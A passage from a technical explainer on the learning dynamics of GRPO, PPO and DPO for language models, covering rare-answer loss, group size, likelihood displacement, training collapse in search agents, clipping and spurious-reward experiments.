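Δz_b = (α/G) [Σ_{i: y_i = b} A_i − π(b) Σ_i A_i]

The first sum covers only the draws of b, and the second covers the whole group. The advantages add up to zero in RLOO and in GRPO, whether or not GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The second sum is then zero, so the change in an action's logit depends only on that action's own draws. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives this for training in which the reward is agreement with the group's most frequent answer. That answer's logit always rises in a group with mixed rewards, whether the answer is right or wrong.

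When the advantages of the sampled actions sum to zero, the update leaves the logits of unsampled actions unchanged. The probabilities of those actions change only through the softmax's normalization, which multiplies them all by the same factor. PPO's advantages need not sum to zero, so its updates can also change the logits of unsampled actions.

Suppose a group of eight draws from the 51-action policy contains the common correct action four times and four different wrong actions once each. GRPO assigns an advantage of +1 to each correct draw and −1 to each wrong one. With a step size of 1, the common action's logit rises by 0.5 and the four sampled wrong actions' logits each fall by 0.125. The common action's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.625. The rare correct action and the other 45 wrong actions were not sampled, so the update cannot distinguish between them, and the probability of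 each falls from 0.0100 to 0.0076.

A rare correct action can still lose probability when it is sampled in the group. If it replaces one of the four draws of the common one, its logit rises by 0.125, but the common action's rises by 0.375, so the rare action's probability still falls, to 0.0093. The guarantee for a single sampled action doesn't extend to a group, because the logits of other sampled responses may rise more.

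If the actions share no parameters, an update on a group containing both correct actions (reward 1) and wrong actions (reward 0) lowers no correct action's logit and raises no wrong action's logit. The total probability of correct actions, which is the policy's success rate on that prompt, therefore rises at any step size and for any group size.

### An update that moves unsampled logits

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, reach a less reassuring conclusion, that the total probability of correct tokens can fall when groups are small. They analyze a different update. Instead of weighting log-probabilities, their surrogate objective adds up the rewards of the sampled actions multiplied by the probabilities themselves:

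(1/N) Σ_i R_i π(y_i)

where N is the number of samples. Raising π(y_i) lowers every other logit b in proportion to R_i π(y_i) π(b). With log-probabilities, the factor π(y_i) cancels, and the effects on b add up to π(b) times the sum of the advantages, which is zero. With plain probabilities, they add up to π(b) times the sum of R_i π(y_i), which usually isn't zero.

In the group of eight above, the centered rewards, four at +0.5 and four at −0.5, add up to zero. Weighted by probability, they add up to 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.98. Because this weighted sum is positive, the surrogate directly lowers the logit of every unsampled action, in addition to the effect of rescaling.

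Liu and colleagues split the change in the total probability of correct tokens into three parts. The parts from sampled correct tokens and sampled wrong tokens are never negative. The part from unsampled tokens can be negative, for example when the sampled rewards are mostly positive and the unsampled correct probability is concentrated on a few tokens. Larger groups leave less probability unsampled, so this part shrinks. The algebra is right for the surrogate, but GRPO's ordinary update on a tabular policy has no part from unsampled tokens, so it doesn't need large groups to keep the total from falling.

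### How often a group misses a rare correct answer

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, use the same surrogate to show that unsampled correct actions can lose probability while the total probability of correct actions rises. The same thing happens in the GRPO example above, so this conclusion doesn't depend on the surrogate.

They also calculate how often a group produces an update without containing a given rare correct answer. Let μ be the policy's success rate on the prompt and τ the probability of the rare answer. The chance that N responses all miss it is (1 − τ)^N. Some of those groups produce no update because all their responses are correct or all are wrong, so

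P(mixed group misses the answer) = (1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

For the 51-action policy, μ is 0.51 and τ is 0.01:

| Group size | Chance of a mixed group that misses the rare correct action |
|---|---|
| 2 | 49% |
| 4 | 84% |
| 8 | 92% |
| 16 | 85% |
| 32 | 72% |
| 128 | 28% |
| 512 | 0.6% |

As group size grows, the chance that a group produces an update but misses the rare answer first rises, because larger groups more often have mixed scores, then falls, because they are more likely to contain the rare answer. Plyusov and colleagues use this curve to reconcile conflicting advice about group size. Very small groups may preserve rare answers because they often produce no update, and very large groups may preserve them because they seldom miss them. The usual sizes in between reduce the probability of rare answers the most.

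This can't be the whole explanation, because a rare correct answer can lose probability even when the group misses no answers. Without division by the standard deviation, the average update points in the direction of the exact gradient at every group size. In the 51-action example, the rare correct action's log-probability falls on average by 0.058 per unit of step size with groups of two, 0.101 with groups of eight and 0.115 with very large groups. The drop also varies less from update to update when groups are larger.

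Sampling matters more when several correct answers start out equally likely. The exact gradient would keep their probabilities equal, but a small group of samples includes some of these answers and not others. The update makes the sampled answers more likely, and from then on even the exact gradient raises their probabilities more than those of the other correct answers. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* describes this as a cycle in which each update amplifies the imbalances of earlier samples.

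### The simulation with 128,000 actions

The simulation in *F-GRPO*, adapted from one in *BroRL*, comes close to isolating that cycle. It has 128,000 actions, of which 10,000 are correct. The correct actions start with a combined probability of about 63%. One of them has a probability of 0.00047, and the other 9,999 have 0.000063 each. Under the exact gradient, all the correct actions would gain probability at the start, so early losses among them come from sampling.

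Plyusov and colleagues ran 1,000 steps with group sizes from 2 to 131,072, four times each. They tracked the total probability of correct actions and the share of the original correct probability that remained, counting any drop in a correct action's probability below its starting value as a loss. A score of 1 on the second measure means that no correct action is less likely than it was at the start.

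The total rose at every group size. The surviving share stayed high with small groups and with the very largest, but collapsed at intermediate sizes, where the policy concentrated on a small subset of correct actions. Only groups of 131,072, which is more than the number of actions, kept the share near 1 throughout. The chance that a group of that size is mixed and misses a particular correct action is less than one in a thousand.

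The simulation trains on the surrogate, so some of the loss comes from a direct push on unsampled logits that is absent in GRPO. The learning rate was also ten times that of the original simulation, but the same pattern appeared at the original rate over 50,000 steps. Plyusov and colleagues acknowledge that the group sizes at which the collapse occurs do not apply to language models.

### Group size and pass@256 on Qwen2.5-7B

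To look for the pattern in a language model, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 39,000 math problems, varying the group size. They measured pass@1, the share of problems the model solves in one attempt, and pass@256, the share it solves at least once in 256 attempts. The math columns average six benchmarks, and the last column averages three that cover science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following.

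| Model | Pass@1, math | Pass@256, math | Pass@256, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.9% | 70.5% | 70.7% |
| Groups of 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% | 67.3% |
| Groups of 4 | 36.4% | 71.1% | 59.7% |
| Groups of 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% | 55.9% |
| Groups of 16 | 38.4% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| Groups of 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% | 61.7% |

Pass@256 on math falls and then partly recovers as groups grow, as the theory suggests. The log-probability of rare correct responses follows the same pattern. The experimenters took the untrained model's correct responses and picked the 1% with the lowest probability under that model. Training lowered the log-probability of these responses by 0.19 per token with groups of two, 0.68 with groups of eight and 0.52 with groups of 32. Some of that drop may reflect unusual wording rather than unusual solution methods.

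However, concentration on one correct answer can't by itself lower pass@256. If a policy solves a prompt with total probability Q, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − Q)^k

which doesn't depend on how Q is divided among correct answers. For pass@256 to fall, the model must have become worse at some problems altogether. Suppose it solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and training changes this to 90% and 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 2% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from 99% to 61%.

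Plyusov and colleagues found a loss of this kind in a maze task with only one accepted route per maze. During GRPO training, the chance of finding the route in many attempts often dropped early and recovered later, even though there were no other correct answers to lose. A tabular policy can't explain this, since separate prompts would have separate logits. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* reports a related split. Problems where performance improved mostly had correct solutions that were likely from the start, while on problems where it got worse, the correct solutions started unlikely and became even less likely.

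### Smaller updates for easy prompts

The remedy in *F-GRPO* is to multiply a group's advantages by (1 − k/G)^γ, where k/G is the share of correct responses in the group. With γ at 0.5, a group of eight with six correct responses gets half its usual weight, and a group of eight with one correct response gets 94%. All responses in a group get the same multiplier, so the method doesn't favor rare correct answers over common ones within the group.

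With groups of eight responses, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's pass@256 on math from 64.1% to 70.3% and its pass@1 from 37.3% to 38.6%. The math pass@256 roughly matches that of ordinary GRPO with groups of 32, using a quarter as many responses. On the other tasks, pass@256 rose from 55.9% to 63.3%.

The multiplier also makes the average update smaller, so Plyusov and colleagues ran GRPO with a learning rate lowered to match. That alone raised pass@256 on math to 69.2%, more than four fifths of the improvement from the multiplier. On the other tasks it reached only 57.9%, so the choice of which prompts to weight less appears to matter more there. Adding a KL penalty to GRPO brought pass@256 on math to 72.0% and left pass@1 about the same. Much of the loss in breadth on math may therefore come from moving the policy too far, regardless of which groups move it.

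### Whether longer or larger training broadens a model

The same experiments suggest that this kind of training can also broaden a model. With groups of two, pass@256 on math was 4.5 points higher than before training. CISPO, a variant of GRPO, reached 73.2% with groups of eight, or 76.8% with the weights from *F-GRPO*. But on the other tasks, every trained version of Qwen2.5-7B scored below the untrained model's 70.7%.

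Plyusov and colleagues also cite two studies that found an expansion. One is ProRL, which trained models for much longer than usual, and in the other, models learned new skills by composing old ones. Liu and colleagues continued from a ProRL model with 1.5 billion parameters that had nearly stopped improving after 3,000 steps with 16 responses per prompt. They compared further training at that group size with groups of 512:

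| Further training | Hours | Math | Code | Reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.7% | 52.0% | 61.3% |
| Groups of 16 | 134 | 62.0% | 52.7% | 61.5% |
| Groups of 512 | 123 | 62.9% | 53.5% | 62.8% |
| Groups of 512 | 174 | 63.0% | 54.2% | 63.1% |

The larger groups did help a model that had stalled, though the gains are small. The reason is hard to establish because each step with groups of 512 also used eight times as many responses in total and a higher learning rate, and more of the groups had mixed rewards. The gains are in single-attempt scores, which can rise when a model becomes more likely to give answers it already favors, so they don't show that the model can solve a wider range of problems.

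*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that narrowing and broadening are two stages of one process. Training first reinforces common actions, including mediocre ones. Once those have converged, further updates may reach better actions that started out unlikely. In the paper's three-action example, a common action's probability first rises and then falls.

For this to happen under the exact gradient, the rare action must get a higher reward than the common one. If a checker gives both a reward of 1, the common action's lead in probability keeps growing, as in the 51-action example. Even a higher reward may not raise the rare action's probability soon enough. If the common action in that example gets 0.9 instead of 1, the rare one becomes the best action, but its log-probability still falls at first, by 0.102 per unit of step size. Exact-gradient training eventually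 converges to the best action, as *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* notes, but here the rare action would keep losing probability for more steps than any training run could take.

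## How an update on one response changes the probability of another

A language model uses the same network for every response, so an update on one response also changes the logits for others, including answers to other prompts. If each action had its own separate logit and rewards were right-or-wrong, a GRPO update could make a correct action less likely only through the softmax's normalization. Because a language model's responses share parameters, penalizing an incorrect response can also make a correct one less likely by changing its logits.

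### The inner-product formula

A response's score function lists how fast its log-probability rises with each parameter. A small change Δθ in the parameters therefore changes the log-probability by about the inner product of Δθ with the score function. For a group of G responses, the update is

Δθ = (α/G) Σ_i A_i ∇log π(y_i)

so the log-probability of any response y changes by about

Δ log π(y) = (α/G) Σ_i A_i ⟨∇log π(y), ∇log π(y_i)⟩

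where ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product. The formula holds whether or not y is in the group, and even if y answers a different prompt. If two score functions have a positive inner product, a step that makes one response more likely also makes the other more likely, and penalizing one lowers both.

For rewards of 0 or 1, the group-standard-deviation identity simplifies the formula. With s as the score function of y, and s̄₊ and s̄₋ as the averages over the group's correct and incorrect responses,

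Δ log π(y) = α σ (⟨s, s̄₊⟩ − ⟨s, s̄₋⟩)

A correct response loses probability if its inner product with s̄₋ is larger than its inner product with s̄₊.

### One correct response and three incorrect ones

A group of four with one correct response has advantages of +1.73 for that response and −0.58 for each of the others. Suppose the correct response's score function has an inner product of 1 with itself and of ρ with each incorrect response's. Its log-probability then changes by

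(α/4) × (1.73 × 1 − 3 × 0.58 × ρ) ≈ 0.433 α (1 − ρ)

| Inner product with each incorrect response | Change per unit of step size | Change if the program ignores the incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +0.650 | +0.433 |
| 0 | +0.433 | +0.433 |
| 0.9 | +0.043 | +0.433 |
| 1.1 | −0.043 | +0.433 |

At 0.9, the three penalties cancel nine tenths of the gain. At 1.1, they exceed the gain, so the only correct response in the group becomes less likely.

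The correct responses still gain on average relative to the incorrect ones, because the gap between their average log-probabilities changes by α σ ‖s̄₊ − s̄₋‖², which is never negative. With an inner product of 1.1, the average log-probability of the incorrect responses must fall by at least 0.048 per unit of step size. The lost probability goes to responses outside the group, which may be correct or incorrect.

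This can't happen to the only correct response when each response has its own logit. The inner product of response a's score function with itself exceeds its inner product with the score function of any other response b by 1 − π(a) + π(b), which is always positive.

### Long and unlikely incorrect responses

An inner product equals the two vectors' lengths multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them. Because a cosine is at most 1, an inner product of 1.1 means the incorrect response's score function is at least 10% longer than the correct one's.

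An incorrect response with more tokens can lower a correct response's probability, because a response's score function is the sum of its tokens' gradients. Suppose the two responses have equal and opposite advantages, the correct one has 100 tokens, and each token's gradient has an inner product of 1 with itself and 0.1 with every other token's, in either response. The correct response's inner product with itself is 100 + 9,900 × 0.1 = 1,090. Its inner product with an incorrect response of 98 tokens is 980, or 0.90 times as much, and with one of 120 tokens it is 1,200, or 1.10 times as much. The original GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length, so the correct response would gain probability in both cases. Versions that drop the division would lower its probability in the 120-token case.

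Low probability is another cause. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden representation. Its last layer multiplies this list by the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token, to get the logits. In that layer, the inner product of two tokens' gradients equals the inner product of their hidden representations times the inner product of their prediction errors. A prediction error is a vector with 1 for the chosen token and 0 for every other token, minus the vector of the policy's probabilities.

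Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and both responses contain the same one. The policy gave it a probability of 0.9 in the correct response and 0.1 in the incorrect one. The prediction errors are (0.1, −0.1) and (0.9, −0.9). Their inner product is 0.18, while the inner product of the correct response's error with itself is only 0.02. If the hidden representations are similar, penalizing the token in the incorrect response lowers its probability in the correct response far more than rewarding it in the correct response raises it.

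### Why on-policy samples partly cancel

Such cases can't be typical of the policy's responses. The score function averages zero over responses sampled from the policy, so any response's inner products with fresh samples for the same prompt also average zero. If a correct response has positive inner products with other correct responses on average, it must have negative ones with incorrect responses on average, so penalizing incorrect responses tends to raise its probability.

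A particular group can still contain the harmful kind of incorrect response, and some correct responses resemble the policy's incorrect responses more than its other correct ones. The cancellation also fails when the samples come from a fixed dataset or an outdated version of the policy.

### Preferring "No" to "Never" can produce "Yes"

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) studies Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on a given set of response pairs, each with a preferred and a dispreferred response. DPO widens the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities, but both can fall. The paper calls a fall in the preferred response's probability "likelihood displacement".

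This effect appeared in an experiment with one prompt and one-token answers. The model had to say whether it agreed with a statement, and it was trained to prefer one answer to another. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and the probability of "Yes" rose. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the answers that became more likely were harmless variants such as lowercase "yes".

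For example, suppose the hidden representation is (−0.137, 0.621), and a group of two responses contains "No", with a reward of 1, and "Never", with a reward of 0. Their advantages are +1 and −1, and the step size is 0.02.

| Token | Row of the unembedding matrix | Probability before | After updating the rows only | After updating the rows and the hidden representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (4, 2) | 0.600 | 0.601 | 0.589 |
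| Never | (8, 0) | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.080 |
| Yes | (0, 0) | 0.300 | 0.299 | 0.331 |

The update moves the hidden representation in the direction of the row for "No" minus the row for "Never", which is (−4, 2). This lowers the logit of "Never" most, but it also lowers the logit of "No" because the two rows point in similar directions. The logit of "Yes" stays at zero, so its probability rises. In the formula, the score function of "No" has an inner product of 1.39 with itself and 2.78 with the score function of "Never".

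Razin and colleagues proved that, with one prompt and one-token responses, the preferred response can lose probability only if the hidden representation changes. When the representation is fixed, the two inner products in the proof are the same as with separate logits, except that both are multiplied by the squared length of the representation. Their difference therefore still has the sign of 1 − π(a) + π(b).

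That result also rules out the squeezing effect as an explanation for this case. Ren (2025) uses this term in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* to describe how penalizing an unlikely response moves probability mainly to whatever is already most likely. For a single pair with a fixed hidden representation, the reward for the preferred token always offsets this effect. Ren attributes the decline in longer DPO runs to the combined effect of penalties on many other examples, which the proof doesn't cover.

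With several prompts or longer responses, the shared unembedding matrix can be enough for an update on one response to change the probability of another. Razin and colleagues show that training on one prompt can lower the probability of the preferred token on another, even when the two prompts have no preferred or dispreferred tokens in common. This influence could explain why training sometimes makes a model better at some problems and worse at others.

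Likelihood displacement can undo safety training. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of its own responses to unsafe prompts, with refusals preferred, lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, and a reward model had chosen between them. Training on only the 5% of pairs whose responses had the least similar hidden representations, adjusted for length, prevented the drop. GRPO with a reward model could also favor one refusal over another, because dividing by the standard deviation turns two refusals' nearly equal scores into advantages of +1 and −1.

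### Single GRPO updates on math problems

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, looked for the effect in GRPO. They sampled eight responses per question and kept only the questions with both correct and incorrect responses. For each question, they reset the model to its starting parameters, made one update and measured the average change in the log-probability of the correct responses. When this log-probability falls or barely rises, they call it lazy likelihood displacement.

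The log-probability fell on a considerable share of AIME questions for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and it barely rose on many MATH questions for Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Setting all negative advantages to zero made the gains several times larger on many questions. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, however, some correct responses gained less with this change, as the formula predicts when the inner products are negative.

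The larger gains are weaker evidence against the penalties than they seem, because Adam's first step after a reset has about the same size whatever the length of the gradient. Without the incorrect responses, the whole step would go toward the correct ones, raising their log-probability more even if the two sets of score functions were unrelated. Ren also describes a version of the experiment with an increased learning rate, and the first-order formula is less accurate for large steps. The outright falls are harder to explain this way.

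The questions with the smallest gains often had incorrect responses that were nearly right. Some contained the right answer in the wrong format. In one response, the model reached the correct answer of 770 several times but kept rechecking its work until it hit the length limit.

### Which tokens do the damage

To explain this, Deng and colleagues extended the theorem about DPO to groups. They express part of the change in a correct response's log-probability as a sum over pairs of tokens. Each term is the similarity of the two tokens' hidden representations multiplied by the similarity of their prediction errors. Pairs within the correct responses usually raise the log-probability, while pairs that match a correct response with an incorrect one usually lower it. An incorrect response that is nearly correct has many tokens that continue similar text in the same way as the correct response,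 so it contributes many large terms that lower the log-probability.

The proof treats each hidden representation as a separate parameter and assumes that all responses start with different tokens. It also leaves out the terms that depend on the unembedding matrix, so a large sum makes a fall more likely but doesn't guarantee one. The sum still predicted the measurements fairly well. Among 57 AIME questions, five of the ten with the highest sums were also among the ten with the smallest gains, compared with about two expected by chance. Among 47 MATH questions, the overlap was six of ten.

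One question asked how many prime numbers below 30 are odd. An incorrect response listed the primes correctly but stopped its list of odd numbers at 27, so it missed 29 and answered 8 instead of 9. The tokens with the highest harmful scores included "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which belong to the correct part of the solution, but GRPO penalizes them as much as the mistake.

The remedy, negative token hidden reward (NTHR), adds up each incorrect token's similarity to all the tokens of the correct responses and reduces the token's penalty if the sum is above a threshold. The threshold depends on how strongly the correct responses raise one another's probability. In the single-update test, removing the penalty from these tokens made the correct responses' probability rise more on every question shown, and by much more than removing it from the same number of random tokens.

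For full training runs, Deng and colleagues multiplied the selected penalties by 2 × |0.5 − p|, where p is the share of correct responses in the group. This is 0 for an even split and 0.75 for one correct response in eight. Accuracy is the average over five math benchmarks:

| Model and training data | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, MATH | 9.5% | 11.7% | 12.7% |
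| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, MATH | 23.1% | 27.0% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 19.1% | 41.1% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepScaler | 19.1% | 37.8% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 31.4% | 33.9% | 36.3% |

All five averages rose, but very small benchmarks strongly affect them. One more correct AIME answer accounts for most of the 0.8-point average gain of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH. For Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy rose by 12.5 points (five problems) on AMC but fell on two larger benchmarks, MATH500 and OlympiadBench. The single-update results support the claim that the method finds the responsible tokens more strongly than these scores support the claim that it produces better models.

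### Training collapse in search agents

Displacement may do more harm when a model works in several steps. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained four Qwen2.5 models with 3 or 7 billion parameters to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. With ordinary GRPO, all four collapsed within 300 training steps, and their reward dropped to zero.

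In the most closely examined run, the log-probability of correct responses at first stayed flat, then declined slowly between about steps 60 and 120, while the reward rose throughout. After that, the log-probability dropped sharply, the gradients grew very large and training failed. The log-probability of newly sampled responses also falls whenever a policy becomes more varied, so this curve alone doesn't show displacement. But in single-update tests on the 3-billion-parameter Instruct model, the log-probability of correct responses fell for more than half of the questions between steps 120 and 140.

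Deng and colleagues identify two causes. First, failed responses increasingly began with a good search. By step 140, the first search in about 60% of them found the same documents as a correct response's, but GRPO penalized that search along with the wrong answer. Second, search results add text that the model would not have written to the context, which makes the model's next tokens less likely and their gradients larger. As the probabilities fall, the prediction errors grow and later penalties do more harm, a cycle they call a death spiral.

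The first cause doesn't by itself explain a steady decline. If a good search improves the chance of a correct answer, its average advantage is positive, however often individual failures penalize it. Something must keep the successes from offsetting those penalties. One possible cause is a mismatch between the software that generates responses and the software that trains the model, which would make the samples slightly off-policy. Others have proposed this explanation, but Deng and colleagues object that it doesn't account for PPO's greater stability in the same task. PPO may be more stable because its value model can credit a good search even when the final answer is wrong.

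Their remedy adds a penalty when a search or answer from a response with a non-negative advantage has become less likely since the program sampled it. If the log-probabilities of its three tokens change by −0.3, +0.1 and 0, their total falls by 0.2, so the penalty applies and counts the first token's full 0.3 decrease. If the second token gains 0.4 instead, the total rises and there is no penalty. The probabilities haven't changed yet at the first update on a batch, so the penalty can only act on later updates. These runs made two updates per batch.

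The scores below are the share of answers that match exactly, averaged over seven datasets. The GRPO scores come from the best checkpoint before collapse in earlier experiments.

| Model | GRPO | PPO | GRPO with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.312 | 0.303 | 0.360 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.336 | 0.325 | 0.441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.350 | 0.431 | 0.480 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.396 | 0.385 | 0.483 |

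For Qwen2.5-3B, weakening the penalty on the final answer's tokens raised the score further, to 0.440, by encouraging the model to search more than once. On the 3-billion-parameter Instruct model, a penalty coefficient of 0.01 only delayed the collapse from about step 200 to step 220, while 0.2 prevented it. The penalty clearly stabilizes training, but this doesn't show what caused the collapse, because keeping the policy near its earlier behavior could stabilize training whatever the cause.

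### What negative updates contribute

If penalties can harm correct responses, a program could simply reward the correct ones and ignore the rest. The average update shows what this would give up. For a prompt with success rate p, and without division by the standard deviation, the two sets of responses contribute

correct responses: (G − 1)/G × (1 − p) ∇p

incorrect responses: (G − 1)/G × p ∇p

Updates on correct and incorrect responses both raise the success rate. Correct responses supply 90% of the average update when the success rate is 10%, but incorrect responses supply 90% of it when the success rate is 90%. Ignoring incorrect responses therefore slows learning mainly on prompts that the policy usually solves.

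It also removes the noise reduction that a baseline provides, because correct responses then have positive weights and incorrect responses have a weight of zero, as with raw rewards of 1 and 0.

The experiments also support this, but only weakly. When Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B without negative advantages, its average accuracy was 39.8%, 1.3 points lower than with ordinary GRPO. One AIME problem accounts for half of that difference. Reducing the penalties on all incorrect tokens, instead of only those that NTHR selected, gave an average accuracy of 40.0%, and the drop came entirely from three AMC problems.

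A less drastic option is to keep the penalties and strengthen the rewards. Gan and colleagues did this by doubling the advantages of correct responses in mostly incorrect groups. In the group of four above, the correct response would then start to lose probability at an inner product of 2 instead of 1. Less displacement could therefore explain some of their accuracy gain, but so could the greater weight on hard prompts.

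## Several updates on one batch, and clipping

The calculations so far mostly assume that the policy being updated also generated the responses. In many training runs, this is true only for the first update on each batch. Later updates reuse the same responses, with a probability ratio to correct for the mismatch between the current policy and the one that generated them, and clipping to discourage large changes. Clipping affects rare and common tokens differently, and researchers disagree about whether it can change a model's behavior even when the rewards are random.

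### Reusing a batch

Generating responses can take up most of the training time, so programs often make several updates from each batch. The *DAPO* run generated 8,192 responses at a time, 16 for each of 512 prompts, and then made 16 updates, each on 512 of those responses. By the last update, the policy had changed 15 times since it generated them. PPO can also go through the whole batch several times.

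Suppose a group of four from the three-action policy contains the first action twice (reward 0.2) and the third twice (reward 0.4). GRPO's advantages are −1 and +1, so with a step size of 1, the first logit falls by 0.5 and the third rises by 0.5. This raises the expected reward from 0.45 to 0.496, because the first action is the worst. Each repeated step on the same group changes the logits by the same amounts. After ten steps, the third action has a probability of 99% and the expected reward has fallen to 0.405. The group didn't include the second action, which has a reward of 0.9, but a new group sampled after the first step probably would have.

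*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman et al., 2017), which introduced PPO, reports that repeated steps on the ordinary objective often cause destructively large changes to the policy.

### The probability ratio

The ratio compares a token's probability under the current policy with its probability when the program sampled it:

ρ_t = π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_old(y_t | x, y_<t)

If a token's probability has risen from 0.30 to 0.36, the ratio is 1.2. The current policy would choose that token 1.2 times as often after the same text, so each old draw of it counts 1.2 times. Since ∇ρ = ρ ∇log π, the gradient of the weighted objective ρA is

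∇(ρA) = ρ A ∇log π_θ

At the first update every ratio is 1, which leaves A ∇log π, the ordinary advantage-weighted gradient.

The correction works only on average over many batches. In the group of four, the average of ρA is 2.5 times the third action's probability, minus the first action's probability, so it is highest when the policy always chooses the third action. GRPO's advantages add up to zero, but weighting them by the ratios can change that sum. At the second step, the ratios are 0.65 for the first action and 1.77 for the third, so the weighted advantages add up to 2.23. This lowers the logit of the unsampled second action by 0.18.

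### When clipping removes the gradient

PPO limits the incentive to move further by replacing ρA with

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where clip replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With ε at the usual 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2:

| Advantage | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Raises the probability | Raises the probability | No gradient |
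| Negative | No gradient | Lowers the probability | Lowers the probability |

Clipping removes a token's gradient only when its probability ratio has already left the clipping range in the direction set by the sign of its advantage. In the group of four, the first step moves both ratios out of the range in this way, so further steps on this group change nothing and the expected reward stays at 0.496.

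A token can also move the wrong way, because updates on other responses change the shared parameters. Suppose a token with an advantage of +1 has fallen to a ratio of 0.5. The unclipped value is 0.5 and the clipped value is 0.8. The objective takes the minimum, 0.5, which still has a gradient, so the update raises the token's probability. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) points out that without the minimum, this token would have no gradient to bring its ratio back up.

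The corrections are uneven because the gradient is proportional to the ratio. A good token at a ratio of 0.1 gets only a tenth of the upward push it would get at a ratio of 1, while a penalized token at a ratio of 5 gets five times the downward push. *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) argues for a limit in these cases, and says the large penalties do more harm in GRPO than in PPO because GRPO penalizes every token of a failed response, including the useful ones.

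*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that clipping doesn't put a hard limit on the ratio. One large step can take the ratio far past the clipping limit, as in the group of four, and updates on other tokens can move it further. If the program makes only one update per batch, clipping does nothing, because every ratio is still 1.

Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs of each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, the best KL penalty averaged 0.74, and using neither averaged −0.39. The last average is negative because of a very low score on one task.

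### Rare and common tokens

With ε at 0.2, a token that starts at a probability of 0.01 stops getting upward pushes once it reaches 0.012. A token that starts at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping doesn't limit its increase. The same is true of any token that starts above 1/1.2, or about 0.83.

| Probability when sampled | Upper limit, ε = 0.2 | Rise in logit to reach it | Upper limit, ε = 0.28 | Rise in logit to reach it |
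|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.18 | 0.0128 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 1.79 | 1.024 | Unreachable |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | Unreachable | 1.152 | Unreachable |

*DAPO* argues that this restricts exploration and reports that the tokens clipped at the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. Its fix, Clip-Higher, raises the upper limit to 1.28 and keeps the lower one at 0.8, because lowering it would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens toward zero.

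The limits reset with each batch, so they slow the rise of a rare token's probability without preventing it. If the ratio never exceeded its limit, raising a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.5 would take at least 22 batches with the usual limit and 16 with the higher one. The token would also have to appear in a well-scored response in each of those batches.

In *DAPO*, raising the upper limit kept the policy's entropy from collapsing, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 36% to 38% with this change. *DLER* (2025) also found that clipped tokens tend to have low probability and high entropy, and that with a higher upper limit, entropy recovered after an initial drop. In the training runs described in *What Broke &amp; Why*, however, raising the limit only delayed the collapse.

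### Gains from random rewards

Clipping became part of a larger dispute when Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained models with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. In the most extreme case, each response earned 1 or 0 with equal probability, whatever it contained. These are the gains of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, after 300 steps of GRPO:

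| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewarding 0.1%, 30% or 70% of responses at random gave similar gains at different speeds. Rewarding no responses had no effect, because all the rewards in each group were then equal and the advantages were zero. Random rewards rarely helped Llama and OLMo models and sometimes made them worse.

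Shao and colleagues traced part of the difference to the Python code that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes, but doesn't run, as part of its reasoning. Before training, 60.9% of its answers with code were right, compared with 28.0% of those without. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. This could explain how accuracy rose, but not why random rewards made code more common.

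### How clipping could favor likely tokens

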